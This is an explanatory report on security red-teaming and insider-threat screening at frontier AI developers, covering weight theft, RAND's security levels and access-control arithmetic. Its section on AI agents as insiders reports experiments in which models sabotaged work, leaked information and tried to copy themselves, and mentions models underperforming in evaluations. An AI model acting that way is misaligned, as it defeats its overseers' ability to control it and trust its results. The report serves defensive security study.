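# Red-teaming and insider-threat screening as security measures at frontier AI developers

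## What is being protected, and what the two measures are

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their assets are mostly digital, expensive to produce and cheap to copy, which makes them attractive to criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services. Security red-teaming and insider-threat screening are two of the measures these companies can use against theft and sabotage, and both are much older than the AI industry. In red-teaming, a company pays skilled attackers to try to break into it, and in screening, it checks and watches the people it has given access.

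### Weights, insights and the training pipeline

A current AI model consists largely of numbers called model weights, which determine how it responds to any input. During training, software adjusts billions of these weights until the model performs well. A leading model's weights fill terabytes of storage, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In late 2023 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file".

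RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* why weights are attractive to steal. They are the product of the computing power, data and technique used to train a model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the money spent training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs hardware, some engineering skill and the model's architecture, which is the structure the weights fit into, though RAND noted that an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

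Theft also removes the developer's control over how the model is used. A company that offers its model over the internet can monitor customers and cut off those who misuse it. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer can't monitor its use, and can remove the refusals by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares a stolen model to one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. It says the risks are similar, but that closed models are on average more capable and that a thief faces none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a company.

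Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which also counted leaks, found at least one and arguably two cases in which a leading model of its day leaked irreversibly. The clearer case is Meta's first Llama model, in March 2023. The small number of known cases is weak reassurance. National security experts told RAND that the best-resourced states' attacks almost never become public, and most intrusions by capable groups go undetected for years.

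Some people in the field doubt that the weights deserve so much protection. William Falcon, the chief executive of Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in 2023 that it was "too late", because open models were catching up quickly and everyone knew how to train them. A Stanford policy brief from the same period argued that evidence of extra risk from openly available weights was still limited. The gap has stayed small: Bengio and colleagues put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If the worry is commercial advantage, a stolen model may therefore be useful for only months. Sella Nevo, one of RAND's authors, responded in an interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). His main fear was misuse, and a model that can help someone do something terrible stays dangerous after a better one appears. The case for protection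 is therefore strongest for unreleased models with dangerous abilities and weak for a model whose equal anyone can already download. RAND saw no value in guarding copies of weights that are already public.

Developers' secrets include algorithmic insights as well as weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from RAND, covers these insights, which are the techniques and design knowledge that developers use to build a model. Better techniques reduce the computing power needed for a given result. For language models, that requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, nearly a threefold gain each year. Unlike stolen weights, which give a thief one finished model, a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which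 trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned of this technique before its inventors published it could have made any language model of its own far more useful, but would still have needed a model to apply it to, along with the chips, data and engineers.

Insights are also much harder to secure than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and raise an alarm when terabytes of data start to move. An insight may be a few lines of code, a slide, or something a researcher remembers. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that some of the most important insights could leak in a conversation at a party.

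The training pipeline is the data, code, machines and people through which a company produces a model. Its code and data contain secrets, so copying them does some harm, which security specialists call a loss of confidentiality. The more distinctive danger is tampering, which they call a loss of integrity. Unlike theft, successful sabotage alters the developer's own model, and the developer may release it without knowing.

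The SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, shows how far this can spread in ordinary software. Intruders corrupted the update mechanism of a widely used product. By Nevo's account, about 18,000 organisations installed a backdoor with their updates, and the intruders then picked more than 200 of them for closer attention. They went undetected for about 14 months.

Both RAND studies deliberately concentrated on theft, so there is less public analysis of tampering, though it remains a concern. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what mattered most. The top priority was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

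### Who counts as an insider

*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. This includes contractors, vendors and repair technicians, as well as people who have left. *Reducing Insider Risk*, British government guidance from CPNI, limits the term to people who exploit their access or intend to. The broader definition is more useful here because much of the danger comes from people who mean no harm.

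Careless insiders hold a secure door open for a stranger, lose a storage device or send a document to the wrong address. At an AI company, they may also talk too much. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted gave the highest priority to human routes, including conference talks and casual conversation as well as espionage.

Other insiders act because an outsider threatens them or their family, or offers them money. RAND listed extortion and bribery among the ways of reaching model weights. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) found that outsiders had recruited or induced 14.0 per cent of the roughly 1,100 malicious insiders in its collection, and that 21.3 per cent had colluded with someone outside.

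Self-motivated insiders act without being recruited. They want money, a better job elsewhere or revenge for a missed promotion, or they believe they are doing the right thing. Other insiders join a company to do harm, sometimes under a false identity. SpyCloud, a security vendor, points to North Korea's schemes to place fraudulent IT workers in Western companies.

NPSA, the UK's National Protective Security Authority, cites a study in which 76 per cent of insider cases were self-initiated and only 6 per cent were deliberate infiltration. If that pattern held at AI companies, screening at the hiring stage would miss most future offenders, because they would not yet have anything to hide. The pattern may not hold, because such studies include only discovered cases, and well-trained spies are among the least likely to be discovered. Probably few of the employers studied held anything that foreign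 states wanted as much as they may want frontier weights.

Nevo offered a calculation that shows why the number of insiders matters as well as their character. Suppose that 50 employees can read the full weights, and that the company is 98 per cent sure that each one will not leak them. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent, so a leak is more likely than not. The 98 per cent is Nevo's assumption, not a measurement, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9 per cent per person, the chance of a leak falls to about 5 per cent. Cutting the group from 50 to five, with confidence still at 98 per cent, lowers it to about 10 per cent. Screening is meant to raise the company's confidence in each person, and access limits reduce the number of people it has to trust.

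### The two measures

Security red-teaming is an authorised simulated attack on an organisation's systems, premises and staff. The attackers receive a goal and some limits, then look for their own way in, as a real adversary would. The exercise tests whether the attack would succeed and how quickly anyone would notice it. Nevo described a $180 USB cable that looks ordinary but lets a remote attacker control the computer it is plugged into. A red team at an AI company might leave one on a supply shelf, wait for an engineer to plug it in, and try to get from that laptop to the servers that hold the weights. If the team succeeded, the company would know which route to close.

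Insider-threat screening means vetting people before they get access and reviewing or monitoring them while they have it. For example, when someone applies to run the computers on which an AI company trains its models, the company confirms that the applicant is the person named on the identity documents, calls former employers on numbers it found itself, and asks about outside interests. If a year later the employee requests permission to read model weights that the job does not involve, a manager talks to them about the request. Screening is one part of a wider insider-threat programme, which also includes access limits, ways for colleagues to report concerns, investigations, and procedures for people who leave.

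A developer has reason to use both measures because each leaves a gap. A red team can play a disloyal engineer and show how much damage that engineer could do, but the exercise cannot show whether the company employs one. Screening can help answer that question, though imperfectly, but it offers little help when someone else has taken over an honest engineer's account. RAND pointed out that precautions against insiders also work against outsiders who pose as insiders or take over their devices. On its five-step scale of security levels, the step meant to stop insiders requires both an insider-threat programme and a red team that tests insider scenarios.

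### Where the measures came from

Red-teaming takes its name from Cold War military exercises, in which American planners assigned the colour red to the side playing the Soviet Union. By the early 1970s the US military was also asking specialists to break into its own shared computers. That work grew into penetration testing, the commercial practice of probing a particular system for flaws. Red-teaming in the security sense is broader than penetration testing because the attackers may combine a software flaw with a deceptive telephone call and an unlocked door.

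Screening grew out of the clearance systems governments use to decide who may see classified material. After large leaks of classified documents in 2010, the United States ordered its agencies to add programmes for detecting threats from people who already held clearances, and it later extended the duty to defence contractors. DCSA (2026), the agency that oversees contractors' security, requires the official in charge of a contractor's insider-threat programme to prove that they have completed a specified training course. According to Infosecurity Magazine, CISA did not issue its general guide to insider threats for other organisations until 2020, and it revised the guide in September 2026 to cover remote work and AI.

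AI companies made their first joint public promise in this area on 21 July 2023, when the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* calls it notable that the text explicitly targeted frontier models, meaning those more powerful than any then available. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to treat the unreleased weights of such models as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs required it, and set up "a robust insider threat detection program". The text contains nothing specific about vetting applicants.

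In the same document, the companies promised red-teaming, by which they meant testing models for dangerous abilities, such as lowering the barriers to developing a biological weapon. They did not promise to let anyone attack their own networks and offices, and the closest they came was a commitment to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses in AI systems. None of this was binding, and Bengio and colleagues cite a later study that found companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly.

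Three years later, the experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked specifications for top-tier security red-teaming second among the most cost-effective steps the field could take. The agenda also called for personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work. Three of its twelve authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers, so some allowance should be made for their commercial interest.

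## How these measures differ from safety testing of models

When an AI company announces that it has red-teamed a new model, it usually means that testers tried to make the model misbehave, which is how the 2023 voluntary commitments used the word. This doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tried to break into the company. Both activities are called red-teaming because AI developers borrowed the word from computer security and changed its meaning.

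Official sources still use the security meaning, as in the glossary entry *red team exercise* from NIST, the US standards agency. The newer meaning reached a wide public in August 2023, when the White House co-hosted a contest at the hacker conference DEF CON and thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. According to *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, participants typed messages to try to coax a model into confidently giving a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET observed that this use of the word leans towards safety (reducing harm from misuse or malfunction) and away from security (defending against malicious people). A clearer name for this work is safety evaluation, which also includes measuring what a model can do.

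| | Security red-teaming | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the testers attack | The company: its networks, premises and staff | The model's behaviour |
| Imagined adversary | A spy, thief, saboteur or disloyal employee | A user who wants harmful help or, in some tests, the model itself |
| Testers' access | Often none at first, or that of an ordinary employee | The model, sometimes with its internal workings and a version without safeguards |
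| What counts as success for the testers | Reaching the weights or another target, ideally unnoticed | Getting harmful output, or showing that the model has a dangerous ability |
| Who sees the result | Usually a few people in the company, sometimes a regulator | The company, often a regulator, and the public in summary |
| What the company fixes | Permissions, software, locks, alarms and staff habits | Training, filters, and decisions about who may use the model |

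Safety evaluators often start with far more access than a security red team, which starts with little because the exercise tests whether it can get more. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers of the most capable models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under it, developers give evaluators access to the model's internal calculations where appropriate, along with the version that has the fewest safeguards. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Evaluators' access is a security risk because anyone who can reach an unreleased model might leak it, so under the code, developers also protect the evaluations against this risk.

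Security holes also tend to be easier to fix than weaknesses in models. A company can often close one with a small change to its code or by cancelling a permission. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that many weaknesses in models have no known fix. Researchers have known for over a decade that slightly altered images can fool image-recognition models, but have made little progress in preventing it. Ordinary computing also has a few permanent flaws, such as the Spectre weakness in processors, but they are exceptions. After a bad safety evaluation, a company may only be able to make the misbehaviour rarer or keep the model from the people most likely to exploit it.

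Outsiders usually learn much more about safety results than about security results, for good reasons. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) advise companies to report their protections against insiders to regulators in a confidential annex, because a public account could guide a malicious employee. They consider reports about a model's own misbehaviour more suitable for a public summary. A company's silence about security red-teaming is therefore weak evidence that it does none.

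### One company, two results

Suppose that before a company releases a model, specialists spend four weeks asking it for help with a biological weapon, and it refuses every time. During those weeks, a contractor who maintains the company's storage and has permission to read the model's weights copies them to a private drive without triggering an alarm. The contractor sells the copy, and the buyer removes the refusals by fine-tuning. The evaluators' finding was correct for the model they tested, but it doesn't apply to the buyer's altered copy. A security red team might have found the contractor's permission, which the evaluators had no reason to look for.

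In the reverse case, a red team spends four weeks attacking the company, with one member playing the contractor. An attempt to copy the weights sets off an alarm within minutes, and the team never gets them. But the model gives detailed help with the weapon to any customer who rewords the request a few times. More guards and stricter permissions would not reduce this danger, because customers can get the harmful answers from the company's own service without stealing anything.

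The results of a company's security tests and its models' safety tests can't stand in for each other. Careful companies may tend to do well on both, but that is a guess about their habits, which neither kind of test measures. A pass is also limited evidence, because, as CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* (2025) notes, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but can't prove that none does. This applies to companies as much as to models.

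Something close to the first case reportedly happened in April 2026. Anthropic had decided against a general release of its model Claude Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own, and offered it only to selected cybersecurity partners. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on the security of unreleased models, reports that an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model on the day the limited release began. Reaching a running model is less serious than copying its weights, since the company can cut off the access. But Anthropic had assessed the danger and chosen its customers carefully, and a weakness in security still let others reach the model.

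### How a dangerous ability raises the security requirement

The two kinds of test are independent, but the result of a safety evaluation should affect how much security the company puts in place. Roughly, the expected harm from theft is the chance of a theft multiplied by the harm a thief could do with the model. Red-teaming gives some idea of the chance, and safety evaluation gives some idea of the harm. If a new model could do ten times as much harm in the wrong hands, the company would have to cut the chance of theft to a tenth to keep the expected harm the same. Nobody can measure either quantity that precisely, but a more dangerous model clearly needs stronger protection against theft.

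Evaluators test a version of the model without refusals to find out what it can do once its safeguards are gone. If that version gives serious help with a weapon, refusals and filters can deal with ordinary customers, but a thief could remove both, so the company has to rely on keeping the weights secret.

The EU code turns this reasoning into a procedure. Developers sort each major risk into tiers according to what the model can do. They also consider the model's current and expected abilities when setting a "Security Goal", which names the adversaries they mean to keep out. They may add protections in stages as those abilities grow. A model less capable than one that anyone can already download is exempt from the security commitment. OpenAI's framework, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes, calls for extra safety and security controls during development once a model reaches, or seems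 likely to reach, the "Critical" capability level, even if the company never releases it. Anthropic has also tied its security standards to capability findings.

Timing is one weak point of this arrangement. The weights exist before anyone has finished testing them, and a company can't build strong security in the week after an alarming result. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, about six weeks before announcing it. The wording about expected and forecast abilities matters because a developer that waits for test results before strengthening its security will act too late.

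Some models may also never go through the evaluation that would lead to stronger security. Companies keep variants for research, including some that don't refuse requests and some deliberately trained to behave badly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that companies should list all such models, check each for danger, and give the riskier ones stronger security by default. This seems right, because a thief who stole a variant without refusals would not have to remove them, yet a rule based only on capability would give that variant the same protection as the public version.

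An evaluation may also underestimate a model's abilities because the testers were not skilled enough or the model underperformed. The code calls for developers to leave a safety margin for such errors. Capability findings are also a poor guide to protecting algorithmic insights, because a technique may be worth stealing even if the model that first used it is harmless. A company therefore needs another way to decide how closely to guard its research.

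Safety testing in turn depends on security, because its results are only as trustworthy as the systems that produce them. Delaney and colleagues warn that a rogue employee or AI model could corrupt evaluations or the training of later models.

### Where the two kinds of testing overlap

Some specialists think the separation has gone too far. Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, want AI red-teaming to become a branch of security red-teaming. They argue mainly that real attackers will use whichever weakness is easier to exploit, whether it lies in the model or in the software around it. They charted the results of an earlier review of 69 papers on security red teams and 99 on AI red teams. None of the security papers reported exploiting an AI component. All the AI papers did, but none reported the preparatory stages of a realistic attack, such as agreeing the rules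 with the host organisation or scanning its systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly criticises AI red-teaming for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting what security specialists have learned over decades.

Others reply that AI differs so much from ordinary software that it needs its own testers, reporting centres and rules, and that making it follow cybersecurity practice would slow a field that is still changing quickly. The answer probably depends on what the company wants to protect. For an AI product that reads email and searches files, the case for a joint team is strong. Microsoft's team works this way, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how it probed both the safety and the security of more than 100 products. But a secure product doesn't show that the developer's model weights are secure.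 Finding out whether a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights still requires a team that attacks the company itself.

### AI agents as insiders

Security measures and safety testing are hardest to separate for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools with limited supervision. Inside an AI company, agents may review code, run experiments or watch for intruders. This work requires accounts and permissions much like those of staff, sometimes including access to training systems or model weights. If an agent misuses that access, its behaviour becomes a security problem for the company.

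Paul Martin, a former head of the British agency now called NPSA, and Sarah Mercer of the Alan Turing Institute apply ideas from personnel security to AI in *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025). They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argue that the definition also fits AI if "entity" replaces "person". They extend the comparison to how insiders develop. An AI agent may be faulty when it arrives, or it may change later because of new data or altered instructions. Outsiders may manipulate it, and it may accumulate permissions, as employees often do. Martin and Mercer conclude that organisations should look for AI equivalents of both the checks they make before trusting someone and the monitoring they do afterwards.

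Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, makes a more legal argument, aimed at US government agencies and their contractors. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reduces insider risk to two elements: authorised access, and actions that cause harm with or without intent. Agents now have authorised access, and in experiments models have sabotaged work, leaked information and tried to copy themselves. The paper therefore calls the risk from AI "functionally indistinguishable" from the human one. Yet most US insider-risk rules refer to "a person" or to "personnel", which may leave agents outside programmes that cover every cleared employee. The paper recommends testing agents in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously, and deciding in advance what behaviour will lead to an agent losing its access.

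They add that behaviour in artificial tests doesn't necessarily carry over to real use, although anomalies have occasionally occurred there too. The point about the gap in the rules still holds, because it depends only on what agents can access. But the phrase "functionally indistinguishable" goes too far, because two insiders who can do the same damage may still call for different precautions. For example, one clause of the EU code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, counts theft and sabotage by models among insider threats, but prescribes background checks for employees and contractors, and isolated computing environments for models.

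Human vetting relies heavily on signs of motive, such as debts and grievances. AI agents have no debts, and Martin and Mercer concede that "benign intentions", one of their four marks of a trustworthy person, is less clear-cut for AI. The nearest equivalent may lie in the system's design, its instructions, or tendencies that nobody planned. Delaney and colleagues treat human insiders and AI misbehaviour as separate threats but ask about means, motive and opportunity for both. Their evidence of motive comes from vetting and records of security violations for employees, and from logs of past misbehaviour and tests that give the system a chance to misbehave for models.

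Martin and Mercer review the usual background checks, including identity documents, criminal records and employment history, and find that none applies directly to an AI system. They suggest loose substitutes, such as the developer's published description of the model, the origin of its training data, or a public register of wrongdoing by AI systems. An upgrade can make even a good record out of date. Nevo's calculation about 50 employees also does not carry over directly, because it assumed that each decides independently, whereas 50 copies of one model share the same flaws. If the company is 98 per cent sure that the model will not leak and the copies always behave alike, the chance that none of them leaks stays at 98 per cent instead of falling to 36 per cent, but if the company is wrong, all 50 may fail together.

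Deterrence is even weaker for an AI. An employee considering stealing weights risks dismissal and prison, but it is unclear whether anyone could meaningfully hold an AI accountable. Martin and Mercer instead aim deterrence at outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI agent, which is sensible but does not address an agent that goes wrong without their help.

Agents are easier to vet than people in one respect, because a company can run thousands of automated tests on a model before giving it access, which no job applicant would accept. These tests are safety evaluations, so the security team needs the safety team's results to vet agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy with human insiders "precise" and argues that no test before deployment can detect an agent that is an insider threat. That conclusion follows from its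 definition, which covers only agents that behave well under test and badly afterwards. The survey leaves open how common such agents are and whether better tests would catch some of them.

Still, a model that does well in initial tests needs limited access and continued monitoring, much as a person who passes screening does. Outside evaluators have begun to test how well AI companies monitor their own agents.

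## How weights could be stolen, and how much security would stop it

To decide how well to guard its weights, a company needs some idea of who might try to steal them and what would stop those people. Much of the field relies for both on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which lists 38 methods of attack, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of security to match each. Later proposals use the same levels, so it matters how RAND arrived at them.

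### Methods of attack and classes of attacker

RAND's researchers searched public records of real attacks and interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, eight of them as senior security staff, and six were government specialists in national security. Only two specialised in insider threats. The researchers listed an attack method if they found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public.

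The methods fall into nine categories. Four cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing someone's login details, defeating the system that controls access, and bypassing that system. A fifth covers weaknesses specific to AI software and services. The other four are interception of data and entry to isolated networks, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which here means reaching the weights through people, for example by bribery or extortion. A strong defence against one category doesn't make up for a weak defence against another, so encryption is little help if the person who holds the key takes bribes.

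RAND ranked attackers by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Class | Resources for one operation | Typical attackers | Level that should stop most of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
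| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers such as intercepting communications | Many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state powers and decades of prior access | The most capable states, in the few operations they care about most | SL5 |

Insiders are in the same class as crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, although some of the precautions differ. The class covers employees who act alone. If a foreign intelligence service recruits an employee, it adds its own money and skill, so the operation belongs in one of the top two classes. A company at SL3 should therefore be able to stop a disgruntled engineer acting alone, but has much less assurance against one who works for a capable state.

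The experts also estimated how likely one operation by each class of attacker was to succeed with each method, on a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 per cent) to 5 (above 80 per cent). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only SL1 security, and counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. Bribery and extortion both scored 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 (a 60 to 80 per cent chance) for crime syndicates and ordinary state operations, and 5 for top-priority state operations. Placing a candidate in a job scored 1 for non-state attackers, 3 for ordinary state operations and 5 for top-priority ones.

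These scores are expert opinions. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the researchers settled on what they called a conceptual "center of mass". Nobody has counted how often attempts to bribe engineers fail, so there is no real success rate to check the scores against. The experts largely agreed about computer intrusion but gave very different answers about human intelligence, physical entry and suppliers. They also agreed less about states than about weaker attackers. The scores are therefore least reliable for spies and bribed employees, the threats that staff screening is supposed to address. The experts did agree that insiders were a significant danger. The order of the scores is more believable than their exact values.

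RAND thought its assessments were more likely to be too low than too high, because capable attackers probably have methods that nobody else has discovered yet. But people who spend their careers on such attacks may overrate the attacks. The scores also describe a single attempt, and a determined attacker may make several. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 per cent.

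### What each security level requires

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. At SL1, which should keep out amateurs, the company's own security staff, rather than a red team, look for flaws at least once a year. New employees get basic security training. Only groups that need the weights can access them, and the company logs who uses them.

Outside testing begins at SL2, where an accredited firm has to review the system and try to break into it before the company treats it as secure. The company also pays outsiders who report flaws, and its security team sends staff fake phishing messages to see who needs more training. The weights stay on servers, not laptops, but everyone on the relevant development team may have access to them. RAND left insiders out of the threats that SL2 should stop, but called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

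Both measures in this report become serious at SL3. The company hires an elite external red team and pays it enough to attempt complicated attacks. It shows the team the system's design and code, and gives it an employee's login details for testing insider threats. The company also has two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. The red team tests the layers separately, and if either fails, the company counts the whole system as failed.

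The insider-threat programme at SL3 starts with background checks on every employee. Those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems go through extensive screening every six months. The company also teaches staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour. RAND cited a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40 per cent of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. The study recorded no such warning in the rest, so reporting by colleagues can't be the only safeguard.

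SL3 also limits what trusted employees can do with the weights. Nobody may simply open them as a file and copy them. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel that restricts how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, must approve each copy.

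The restricted channel can reduce the need to trust researchers by limiting how much data each one can transfer out. RAND's example is a quota of one gigabyte per researcher per month. At that rate, a single researcher would need more than 80 years to extract a one-terabyte model. The researchers advised companies to assume that a tenth of the data or less could be enough for a thief. Extracting a tenth would take one person about eight years, but 50 people working together could do it in two months. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some considered them extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

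At SL4, which should stop most state operations, the red team must have a record of dealing with capable foreign intelligence services. Testers attack from outside, but they also start at the server that holds the weights and look for ways to get data out, and they test the locks and guards. The insider programme puts everyone with access to the company's internal network under rules like those the US government uses for people who handle classified information. For people with direct access to the weights, it is closer to the programme that checks the reliability of people who work with American nuclear weapons. The company also vets its investors, since an investor might press it to weaken its security.

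SL5 adds a permanent team that searches for unknown flaws in any software the system depends on. No one, however senior, may be alone with the system. Executives and people who handle sensitive material get bodyguards and help from counterintelligence specialists, which makes them harder to threaten. SL5 has eight independent layers of defence, up from four at SL4 and two at SL3. In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, partly because some of the hardware did not exist. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that putting the necessary measures in place could take five years.

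The experts mostly agreed on the contents of the first two levels and disagreed more as the levels rose. At the top, some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. The match between levels and attackers is a reasoned guess by well-informed people, because nobody has compared SL2 and SL3 companies to see which lose fewer secrets.

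### Fewer people with access

In a newsletter about the study, RAND named three steps that companies could take immediately: authorise fewer people to access the weights, set up insider-threat programmes, and hire outside red teams to imitate the relevant attackers. In the study's summary, RAND listed urgent priorities for frontier developers, which it said companies had not yet carried out comprehensively, although most were feasible within about a year.

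The case for authorising fewer people is partly arithmetical. Suppose that each person with access has a 0.1 per cent chance of being compromised, whether because they turn disloyal, give in to a threat or lose control of their account. If the risks are independent, as in Nevo's calculation about leaks, the chance that at least one of N people is compromised is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)^N

With 1,000 people, this comes to about 63 per cent. With 50 people, it falls to about 5 per cent.

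The 0.1 per cent is an illustration, since nobody has measured the true figure for AI companies. The result also depends on the period it covers. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, a group of 50 has about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one compromised member over five years.

Colleagues' risks tend to be linked, although it is convenient to assume they are independent. An unpopular management decision may anger a whole team, a disloyal employee may recruit a friend, and a single software flaw may let an outsider take over many accounts. If each person's risk stays at 0.1 per cent, such links make it less likely that anyone is compromised, because compromises cluster. In the extreme case, where all 1,000 people are compromised together or not at all, the chance of any compromise is only 0.1 per cent, but almost no internal safeguard would work if it happened.

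The formula also assumes that everyone faces the same risk, however few people have access. A determined attacker would probably concentrate on whoever remained. If cutting the group from 1,000 to 50 raised each remaining person's risk to 1 per cent, the chance of at least one compromise would be about 39 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if individual risk had stayed the same. At 2 per cent each, it would be about 64 per cent, and the company would have gained nothing. But a smaller group is also easier to screen and protect, which lowers each person's risk. Cutting access is most valuable when the company puts some of the effort it saves into screening and protecting the people who keep it.

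Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. The restricted channels at Security Level 3 (SL3) are a compromise, because they let more people use the weights without letting them take a copy.

### How two-person control changes the sum

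If a sensitive action needs the approval of two authorised people, one compromised person is no longer enough. The chance that a group contains at least two is one minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

1 − 0.999^N − N × 0.001 × 0.999^(N−1)

The table applies both formulas to the original group of 1,000 and to the three limits that RAND suggested for SL3.

| People with access | Chance of at least one compromised person | Chance of at least two |
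|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 26% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.46% |
| 50 | 4.9% | 0.12% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Two-person control reduces risk much more in a small group than in a large one. Among 1,000 people, it cuts the risk by a little more than half, because a group that size may well contain two compromised people. Among 50, it cuts the risk by a factor of about 40. A company that required a second signature but let 1,000 people sign would therefore lose most of the benefit.

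These figures assume that two compromised people know about each other and can arrange to approve each other's requests. The company can make this harder by choosing approvers at random. If two of 50 people are compromised, each request from one has a 1 in 49 chance of going to the other.

Links between colleagues matter more here than in the earlier calculation, and this time they raise the risk. Suppose that one compromised employee in ten persuades a colleague to join in. In a group of 50, the chance of having at least two compromised employees then rises from 0.12 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. The formula also leaves out honest approvers who sign without reading, though they are just as useful to a thief as dishonest ones.

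An outsider who takes over two employees' computers can also supply both signatures. At SL4, RAND therefore added a delay, for example 24 hours, before a change to the code that controls access to the weights takes effect. This gives other staff time to notice a change that an intruder proposed and approved overnight. At SL3, the two-person rule covers changes to sensitive code as well as copying, since someone who could rewrite the controls on their own wouldn't need permission to get past them. The rule also offers some protection against tampering with a model.

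### Why people matter more for research secrets

Two-person control works on a file because a computer can block copying until a second person approves it. Neither that rule nor a limit on data can stop an engineer from describing an algorithmic insight to a friend.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the weights study to such insights in 2026. They kept its five classes of attacker and nine categories of attack, carried over 38 attack methods, and added six more, including leaks through former employees and conversations in which outsiders draw out information. Because so many people, devices and documents hold insights, a method that would be only a first step towards stealing the weights can be enough to reveal an insight.

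This evidence also comes from expert judgement, but from a smaller group of twenty specialists, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten in writing. Three had expertise in human intelligence attacks and only one in AI research. The specialists gave priority to human routes. They also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, including the use of exposed passwords and leaks through former employees, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A group with more AI researchers might have given more weight to how much of this knowledge people must share to do the work.

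The main defence that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1 per cent risk of being compromised, the chance that at least one of them is compromised is 63 per cent. Dividing them into 20 groups of 50 does not change that, but the chance for any particular group is only 5 per cent, and a single leak exposes one group's secrets instead of everyone's. Compartmentalisation helps less when one short idea is valuable by itself, as some of the most important insights have been.

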